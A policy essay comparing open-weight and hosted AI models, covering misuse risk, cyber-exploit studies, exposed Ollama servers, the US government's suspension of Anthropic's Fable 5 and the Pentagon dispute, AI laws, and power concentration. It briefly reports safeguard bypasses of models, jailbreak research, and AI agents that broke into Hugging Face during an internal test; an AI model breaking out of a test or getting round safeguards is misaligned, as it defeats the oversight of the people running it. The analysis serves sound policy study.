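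Both sides have a stake in this question. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Z.ai helped write the framework that holds up its own release as an example. Government tests of similar models support Anthropic's finding. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but complied when the testers asked again. British and American government testers later found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The staged release of GLM-5.3 may have given Z.ai's partners time to prepare, but the published model still lacked strong safeguards.

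### Tracing a model after release

After a model is released, its developer may still want to know where it is being used. Users can leave out any watermark that the software adds to the text, so researchers have tried hiding one in the weights. But people often make that watermark undetectable by accident when they fine-tune the model, merge it with another or compress it to save memory.

Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but covering a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Models made by merging several others are harder to trace, because most current methods look for only one parent. Tracing is therefore more useful for investigating a suspicious model than for monitoring all of them.

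Tse and colleagues also recommend that providers share warnings about misuse. If customers are abusing a hosted model in a particular way, other people are probably trying the same thing with a downloaded model of similar ability. The provider can tell other developers, hosts and possible victims what to look for. These warnings can't stop anyone from running a downloaded model, and they require some companies to keep hosting models and recording their use.

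### When an added risk is small

Supporters of a release often argue that it poses little marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what existing tools already pose. Developers who make this argument usually reason that comparable tools are already available, so a person with harmful plans would use those if the new model stayed private. On this view, publishing the model causes little extra harm and benefits many other people.

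The first premise depends on which tools count as available. A hosted model that refuses to help an attacker can't replace an open-weight model that complies, even if the hosted one is much more capable. Thinking Machines was therefore right to compare Inkling mainly with models whose weights were already public. By that comparison, the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of capability adds the most risk, and later ones add much less.

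Zhang argues that it also matters who the attacker is. A state weapons laboratory may learn nothing from a model that would teach a beginner a great deal. On a test of practical biology knowledge before its release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, then the company's frontier hosted model. The best models came within five points of the score OpenAI expected from a human expert. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss, so its release added little on that test. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

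Comparing each model with the one before also hides gradual increases in risk. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 5%, every developer could truthfully call its own increase small, but the risk would have risen by 63% overall. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative change from time to time. A developer that follows this advice may have to withhold a model that is only slightly more dangerous than one its competitor has just published.

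### The gap between open-weight and hosted models

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how long an ability has been available only from companies that can monitor its use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and looks for the first day that a publicly available closed model matched it. Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. For hacking, estimates come from AISI's tests and an Epoch AI index, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

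| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| **General** | Amazon Ergo | 177 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| **Length of task** | Leading models | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| **Single hacking tasks** | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| **Long simulated attacks** | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
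| **Hacking overall** | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

These figures measure slightly different things. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag then grew by a day every day. All the comparisons use publicly available models, so the lag behind the companies' private models is probably longer. AISI considers its long attacks weaker evidence than its single tasks because it has fewer long attacks. The main one has 32 steps against a simulated company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no staff defending it, so success doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

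AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap in hacking has narrowed. It describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic used it this way in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders before models with similar abilities became widely available. Fasano and colleagues report that this early access led to the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later and could also build complete attacks by itself. Hosting therefore gave defenders a useful but short head start, and users are protected from a flaw only after the software maker fixes it and they install the update.

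*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested what happens during that delay. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix for its Firefox browser before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked out which flaws such fixes repaired and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords. The computing for the attack cost about $1,000.

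GLM-5.3 made it cheap and largely automatic to exploit flaws revealed by published fixes, during a period when users had no update to install. It added little else, since skilled hackers already knew the method and the model was months behind the best hosted ones. A provider that saw someone preparing such an attack on its own service could have closed the account. Once the weights were public, the best remaining defence was to shorten the wait for an update, and an open-weight model can also help with that by finding flaws or speeding up repairs.

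A model's price can matter as much as its ability. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

### What outsiders can inspect and repair

Release also gives outsiders ways to oversee the model. OpenAI decided which records METR's investigators could see and which dates those records covered, but researchers can examine GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's permission and publish what they find, even if it is embarrassing. Others can repeat their experiments on the same weights, which may be impossible with a hosted model that its developer has since changed or withdrawn.

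Much of what researchers know about the weakness of refusals comes from studies that depended on open weights, several of which Thinking Machines names. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open weights to find strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in the models they studied depended on a single pattern of internal activity, and Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. These studies could help attackers, but they also showed developers that their safeguards were shallow. Zou's attacks also worked on closed models, so hosted providers learned from them too.

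Independent researchers were able to do safety work on a model near the frontier after DeepSeek released R1's weights. AISI also uses open-weight models in some of its research. A developer that hosts its model can let outside researchers examine the model's internal workings, but it chooses who they are and may leave out its harshest critics.

People can repair an open-weight model without waiting for its developer. A hospital that found a dangerous error in medical answers could fine-tune its own copy and test the result before using it. The winners of a US government competition in automated cyber defence fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI turned gpt-oss into classifiers that check text against a written policy. Like the developer's own fixes, such repairs don't help people who keep the old copy.

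Users with a copy of the weights can also check that a model has not changed by computing a short fingerprint of the file and comparing it with that of the version they tested. Altering even one weight produces a different fingerprint. Customers of a hosted service normally have to trust the provider's account of which version is running, and much the same is true for people who send requests to an inference host, even if the weights are public.

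Outsiders who have a model's weights but not its training data can't always find where a flaw came from. The weights also contain no record of what users have done with the model, so researchers can test how it behaves but can't reconstruct an incident from the weights alone.

### Self-run models on the open internet

Some people who run their own models expose them to strangers, usually by mistake. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but one common way of installing it can open it to the whole internet, and it doesn't require a password. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for exposed installations almost every day for a year. They found them at 10,473 addresses on the first day, in February 2025, and at 16,059 on the last.

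Of all the addresses Xu and colleagues found, 26% appeared on a single day and half on no more than five, though some may be the same machine under a new address. They also checked whether owners fixed five known security flaws in Ollama. Depending on the flaw, only 0.4% to 2.9% of the affected addresses had upgraded by the end of the study, though many others had gone offline. These flaws were in the software rather than the models, but the upgrade rates give some idea of how slowly a correction might spread when nobody can install it for everyone.

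Elzer and colleagues studied what strangers do when they find such a machine. They set up four honeypots, which are decoys that imitate a real service and record whoever contacts them. Two ran in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. In each place, one decoy gave only fixed replies, while the other remembered a visitor's earlier requests and could answer simple sums. The researchers added delays to make the replies more convincing. None of the decoys ran a real model, so visitors couldn't use them to cause harm.

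Over 84 days in the summer of 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% were only queries for information, such as which models were installed. Most prompts were trivial tasks, such as multiplying two numbers, probably sent to check whether a model was really there. Some visitors tried to mine cryptocurrency or steal passwords for cloud accounts. Visitors sent 501 requests to download models with their refusals removed, but only 19 prompts for plainly harmful content, such as a recipe for an illegal drug.

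The visitors seem to have been more interested in free computing and stolen passwords than in dangerous answers. But the 19 prompts are poor evidence of how often people misuse open-weight models. A visitor with a serious request might have recognized the decoy and left, and someone planning an attack has little reason to send the details to a stranger's computer when they could run the model privately.

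### Where control remains

Many people who use open-weight models still depend on a company that could refuse to serve them:

| | What it can do | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| **Inference host** | Filter requests, keep logs, close accounts | People who use a laxer host or run the model themselves |
| **Model repository** | Remove a file or restrict who downloads it | People who already have it or find another copy |
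| **Cloud company** | Warn customers, change unsafe settings, end a rental | People with their own machines |

Inference hosts have the most power, because they receive the requests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put the daily traffic of Fireworks, one such host, at twice what OpenAI's API was handling at the end of March. A few large hosts could therefore monitor much of the use of open-weight models if they chose to, though users would lose as much privacy as they do with any hosted provider.

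The people who run model repositories can see who publishes a model but not what others later do with it. Hugging Face struggles to find and remove uploads that break its rules, partly because it hosts so many. The original developer's limits on use often disappear when someone uploads an altered version.

Cloud companies can help with oversight because many self-run models are on rented machines. In the study by Xu and colleagues, ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for almost 47% of the daily sightings of exposed installations. These companies could warn affected customers or stop offering setups that leave Ollama open to anyone. But a company that only rents out machines doesn't normally read the prompts, so it is better placed to fix an unsafe setting than to notice fraud.

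Cost keeps some people dependent on these companies. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and altering them takes expensive machines and expertise. But a successful criminal gang could easily afford the $10,000 server that runs DeepSeek-V3 for one user. An attacker could also rent machines for the $1,000 Firefox attack, and the cloud company might not notice anything unusual.

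The hardest users to oversee are those who run their own copy of a model on their own machines. For example, no model developer can switch off the system for monitoring SIM cards in Mali, and its operators don't need another company to run the model for them. Only someone with authority over those operators or their machines could stop them.

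## How governments and outsiders oversee the companies that host AI

A government can control a hosted model by giving an order to one company, but to control a downloaded model it has to find the people who run it. British factory law is an early test of whether work is easier to oversee when it is gathered in one place. Parliament sent inspectors into factories decades before it did much for people who worked at home.

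### Four inspectors for 4,000 mills

The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills and limited those aged nine to 13 to 48 hours a week. It also created inspectors who could enter any factory and impose penalties. EBSCO's *Factory Act* explains that the national government appointed them to make them less open to local influence.

But there were only four inspectors, and UK Parliament puts the number of mills at 4,000. An inspector who visited two mills a day, six days a week, would have needed about 19 months to see his quarter of them once. Many owners evaded the Act.

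The inspectors also struggled to establish children's ages, which determined their legal hours, because England did not register births nationally until 1837. Children had to get age certificates from local doctors, but according to Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors*, the certificates failed to keep children under nine out of the mills.

The first inspectors probably deserve little credit. Few children under nine were working in factories by 1833, and Galbi found that the share of children in cotton mills was already falling before there were effective laws. But the inspectorate survived and grew as Parliament passed further acts.

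The 1833 Act did not cover people who worked at home. According to Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)*, an act of 1878 extended the law to almost all manufacturing, including workshops. Even then, an inspector needed the occupier's consent, a warrant or a minister's written authority to enter a room where people also lived. Parliament took longer to address low pay among home workers, acting 76 years after it created the factory inspectors. *A History of Factory Legislation* ends its list of laws with the Trade Boards Act of 1909, which set up boards to fix minimum pay in a few trades, including some with many home workers.

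Well before factory inspectors checked on employers to protect children, employers could check on people who worked at home. Mokyr notes that acts passed between 1777 and 1790 let employers enter workers' premises, ostensibly to curb the embezzlement of yarn. One historian he quotes thought that small masters had little independence left by then "except the choice of hours".

This history partly supports the idea that concentrated production is easier to inspect. Britain had about 250,000 domestic cotton weavers. If each had worked in a separate house, each of the four inspectors would have had 62,500 homes to visit instead of 1,000 mills. But 1,000 mills were still too many for one inspector, and even inside a mill, he had to rely on a doctor's word for a child's age. The history more strongly supports the idea that inspecting scattered work is more intrusive, since watching a home worker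 requires entering a home.

The strongest AI models come from so few companies that four inspectors could visit them all in a week. But inspectors cannot tell what a model is able to do by walking around a data centre, so they would have to test it or rely on the company's tests. To check on someone who runs an open-weight model at home, they would have to search that person's computer.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5

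On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register (2026) published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which AI companies could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualified. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

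The export-control order that made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came ten days later, in the week of their release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no specific details of the security concern. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The programmer Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute that evening. He got his last reply at 9:58 p.m. and an error message a minute later. The government took less than five hours to remove a model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

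The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 as the first time the US government had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. The government acted because Amazon reported that its researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

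Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. If its tests were right, though, officials acted against the model they could reach, which was not necessarily the most dangerous one. The order took the ability away from users whom Anthropic was monitoring, while anyone could still get it from Kimi K2.7, which no government can recall.

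The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had worked with officials to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to new models and their safeguards, advance copies of its misuse reports, and computing power for official tests. The order therefore led to a stronger safeguard and much closer cooperation, ten days after the White House had described such cooperation as voluntary.

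### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely, but on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, it offered the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners and that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* mentions only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hackers.

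Officials announced no formal order this time. OpenAI may have been happy to cooperate for a few weeks, but it had just seen the Commerce Department restrict Fable 5, a model from its competitor Anthropic. When those controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls the result an ad hoc regulatory environment.

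The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review, and that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. One former White House adviser thought this might give Chinese developers of open models a "boost". In October, Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it.

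Like the 1833 Act, this arrangement covers only the work that is easiest to inspect. A company could try to avoid the review by publishing its weights, but the review might still apply before publication, and most companies would lose far more revenue by publishing than by waiting 30 days.

### Whether the government's power was accountable

Hosting gave the US government power over both models, but companies and the public could do much less to hold the government to account for how it used that power. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. No public rule set how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards had to be before officials would step in.

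Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the government's decision arbitrary and notes that the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether safety or hostility had motivated it. Conner is more cautious in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model and that this action may have been legitimate, but he objects that Congress never approved a licensing system. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, provided that officials disclose their actions, companies can challenge them in court, and perhaps Congress can overrule them.

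The government's position has some merit. It had learned that people could get around the safeguards on a three-day-old model that was unusually good at hacking. If the weakness had been serious, attackers would have learned from a public hearing where to look. The restrictions also ended in less than three weeks, after Anthropic made a change that officials could test.

That may excuse a few days of secrecy, but the framework is a standing procedure, and the companies' customers still could not read it months later. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed compulsory licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. A voluntary system gives judges less to review. A company also has little reason to sue when it hopes to get its best model back within weeks and expects to need the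 same officials' goodwill for the next one.

The events of June therefore improved one safeguard through discretionary power, and they fell well short of accountable oversight. Anthropic supports giving the government authority to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic would also benefit, because its competitors would have to follow the same rules.

### The Pentagon's dispute with its supplier

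Anthropic did go to court over an earlier dispute with the government, which was its customer. The US military had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. In talks over a new contract that autumn, the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

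On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. In a memo dated 2 March, the Pentagon warned that it would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

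Such a fear would make sense for an ordinary hosted model, which its developer can change overnight. But US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows that the Pentagon's arrangement was different:

| | Commercial Claude | Claude on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeing requests** | Anthropic's safeguards check them as they arrive | Anthropic cannot see them |
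| **Blocking harmful use** | Safeguards can intervene | A monitor scores the risk of requests but cannot intervene or report to Anthropic |
| **Changing or stopping the model** | Anthropic can do it | Anthropic cannot do it |
| **Limits on use** | Contract and technical safeguards | Contract and the model's training |

Anthropic supplied a fixed copy of the model. To change it, the company had to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon would test before anyone used it. Anthropic could not check whether the military was respecting the two restrictions the company cared about most. Although Anthropic had given up most of the control that hosting normally provides, the government still treated it as too powerful a supplier.

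Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its warning that Anthropic had a back door into the system, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them and had given it no chance to respond first. The law also required them to consider less intrusive measures, but the record did not show that they had.

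The government's actions made its fear hard to believe. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. The day after the Pentagon formalized the designation, the official who had written the memo emailed Anthropic about a contract and thought the two sides were "very close".

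The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law. A month later, on 25 September, a different court, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk.

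The hearing in May suggests that the judges had in mind influence beyond a real-time kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas was willing to set aside the fear of such a switch because the Pentagon had a further concern: "The model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer said there was a real prospect that Anthropic would add new restrictions. Even a customer with a fixed copy eventually needs newer models, and the developer decides how to train them and on what terms to supply them.

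An open-weight model would spare the Pentagon the negotiations, but even with the weights, no one can foresee everything a model will do. The Pentagon would still depend on someone else to publish the next version.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision underrated the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to punish the company in the rest of its business. As Anthropic's lawyer argued in the other case, a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

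The designation put pressure on Anthropic far beyond its military sales. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

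### What the laws require of developers

Several legislatures have written rules that companies can read in advance. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares it with New York's law and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027. The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever the company is based.

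| | Main duties | Notable enforcement power |
|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Not compared here |
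| **EU AI Act** | Document the model; for the riskiest models, also test them, secure them and report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of a model from the market |

The American fines are small relative to the companies' revenue, and the threat of bad publicity may matter more. New York's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest of them.

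A developer's duties under SB 53 still apply if it publishes its model's weights. The law defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which covers a download as well as an API. The EU law exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation, unless the model poses what the law calls systemic risk. It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A model whose licence makes large companies sign a separate agreement, as Amazon's licence for Ergo does, probably wouldn't qualify for the exception.

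Even when all developers have the same duty to report incidents, regulators learn less about models with published weights, because the developers of those models can report only the incidents that other people tell them about. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model would also not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the state laws yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals in Congress as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring approval in advance. For open-weight models, advance approval matters more than the power to block a model later, because officials'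 only good opportunity to stop one would be before its release.

Rules for open-weight models also face more legal obstacles. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government only a narrow way to regulate them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still help, but only at certain chokepoints. Hosting is one chokepoint officials have considered. In 2025, according to Axios, the administration discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule would affect companies that host the models but not someone who had already downloaded one.

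### What outsiders can see

The public learns most of what it knows about hosted models from the companies that run them. SB 53 requires some of this disclosure, but reports of critical incidents go to California's emergency services office, which publishes only anonymous summaries. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. These summaries are useful because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal OpenAI test.

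It is less clear that SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the break-in itself. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could still be disputing whether those conditions were met when the 15-day reporting deadline passed.

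Government testers can see more than the public, but they don't always share what they find. Days after the executive order in June, officials reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations. Some findings have come out since, including those on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Secrecy can keep methods of attack from spreading, but it leaves customers to rely on the developer's account of how well its safeguards performed. After the June dispute, for example, the public learned from Anthropic that CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

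Outsiders also can't judge whether the government is testing the right models. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any threshold, whether a published amount of computing or a classified test score, should only be a first screen. A developer can train a model just below a computing limit, then make it more capable with further training that needs little computing. Regulators would therefore have to look for important changes after release and require incident reports.

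Independent investigators currently depend on the company's permission. METR could examine the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI chose which dates METR could look at. The Illinois law should reduce that dependence from 2028, when large developers will need an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require such audits. The audits will be more useful if auditors can choose which records to open and don't fear losing a client over embarrassing findings. Britain's government dealt with a similar problem in 1833 by appointing the factory inspectors itself.

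Courts have been better at getting information from both companies and officials. The public knows how little control Anthropic had over Claude on military systems because the company had to support its case with sworn evidence. The government had to produce its four-page memo, which showed how little it had written down to justify the designation. But a lawsuit brings out only what is relevant to the dispute, and it takes time. Lin issued a temporary order in Anthropic's favour within a month, but her final ruling came six months after the designation.

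Of the three main federal bills, the SAFE AI Act would come closest to factory inspection, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch internal tests without needing an invitation for each visit. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

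## Whether centralized deployment concentrates power

The US government could take Claude Fable 5 away from everyone because a single company ran it. Running a model that many people depend on also gives the company power. It has market power if it can raise prices or turn customers away without losing much business. It has power over information if it sees what people ask and decides how the model answers. Political and military power, the ability to get one's way with governments or by force, is harder to attribute to hosting a model, because rich companies already lobbied governments before they had AI.

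### Prices, prompts and lobbying

A provider that hosts a model can raise its price at short notice, and customers who have built software around the model must then pay or switch. Switching is fairly easy for most work in late 2026, with gateways such as OpenRouter. Open-weight models also limit what providers can charge for closed models on tasks both do well. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites the argument that open weights could, for such reasons, act as a check on large technology firms.

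The check is weakest for the best models, which only a few companies can afford to build. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If one of these companies refuses to serve a business, that business may have to use a worse model than its competitors do.

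Hosting also lets the developer see how its customers work. A company that handles a law firm's contracts and a bank's code could learn enough about both trades to compete with them. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) think AI companies want to capture the value that entire industries create, and they name legal services as one target. A contract that bars the developer from keeping records reduces this danger, though the customer must trust the developer to honour it.

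The developer can also change how the model answers. OpenAI unintentionally made one version of GPT-4o flattering, and it reached users within days. A developer could deliberately distribute a bias towards a political candidate in the same way, and users might take much longer to notice it. Publishing the weights lets people retrain the model, but *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that even then the creators largely decide which values go into it.

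Political influence depends more on money. Schneier and Sanders report that groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of a New York congressional primary. Technology leaders have put tens of millions into such groups, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Officials in Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. After the developers sued, the township settled and let the project go ahead.

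Hosting adds to this influence by bringing in revenue, but a company can also pay for lobbying with profits from advertising or chip sales. Publishing the weights would not have helped Saline, because open-weight models also need data centres.

### A model of headquarters and local managers

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners could not run an economy from the centre because people on the spot hold too much of the useful knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens if AI can collect that knowledge. In one example, a café chain modelled as a headquarters and two local managers, they ask whether headquarters or the managers should own the cafés.

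Ownership matters because no contract can cover everything. A café manager who spends months learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat will later have to bargain over the extra profit this brings. If she owns the café, she can threaten to carry on alone, so she expects a larger share and has more reason to make the effort.

Two numbers describe the trade-off. The gain from coordination, λ, is how many times more valuable a little extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together rather than one. Local autonomy, α, compares what the manager's extra effort is worth when she runs her café alone with what it is worth when she works with headquarters. It runs from 0, if she can achieve nothing alone, to 1. Central ownership is better if

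λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 comes from the way the model divides profit. Each party receives the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join the business, a rule called the Shapley value. There are six orders:

- In three of them, the manager arrives before headquarters and has to work alone. Her effort then earns α if she owns her café and nothing if she doesn't.
- In one, she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. Her effort earns λ if headquarters owns both cafés, and 1 if she brings her own.
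- In the other two, she arrives last, and ownership makes no difference.

Adding these up gives λ under central ownership and 1 + 3α under local ownership. Suppose coordination doubles the value of effort, so that λ is 2:

| | Manager's incentive if headquarters owns | Manager's incentive if she owns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **α = 0.2** | 2 | 1.6 | Central ownership is better |
| **α = 0.5** | 2 | 2.5 | The condition does not settle it |

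When α is 0.5, the managers would work harder if they owned the cafés, but central ownership could still be better. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, and its extra investment could outweigh the loss of the managers' effort. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to be better.

The result reverses if the manager cannot pass on her knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a café without the manager who knows how to run it. Letting her own the café increases her effort without changing headquarters' incentives, so local ownership is better however large λ is. This is a mathematical version of Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument by learning from transcripts, sales records and the habits of experts, which lets headquarters copy personal know-how.

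AI can also help headquarters deal with more cafés at once. For N similar managers, of whom headquarters can coordinate only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

With ten managers and α at 0.2, the right-hand side is about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five cafés and 1.2 if it can handle all ten. A λ of 2 meets the condition only in the second case.

However, headquarters in this model represents the owner of the cafés, not the company that supplies the AI. A chain could centralize its decisions using an open-weight AI model on its own servers, and a hosted AI model could serve a thousand independent cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model applies to hosting mainly when a provider learns a trade from its customers and then takes over their decisions. They also note that headquarters can threaten to cut a manager off from the whole network, while the manager can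 withhold only her own café. A large AI provider has a similar advantage over each of its customers.

"Better" here means that the parties produce more in total. The managers or customers may still end up no better off, which was Marglin's complaint about factory owners.

### Evidence from shops, and Goldfarb's reply

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take much of their evidence from retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Over a similar period, the share of the four largest firms rose from under 15% to more than 40%.

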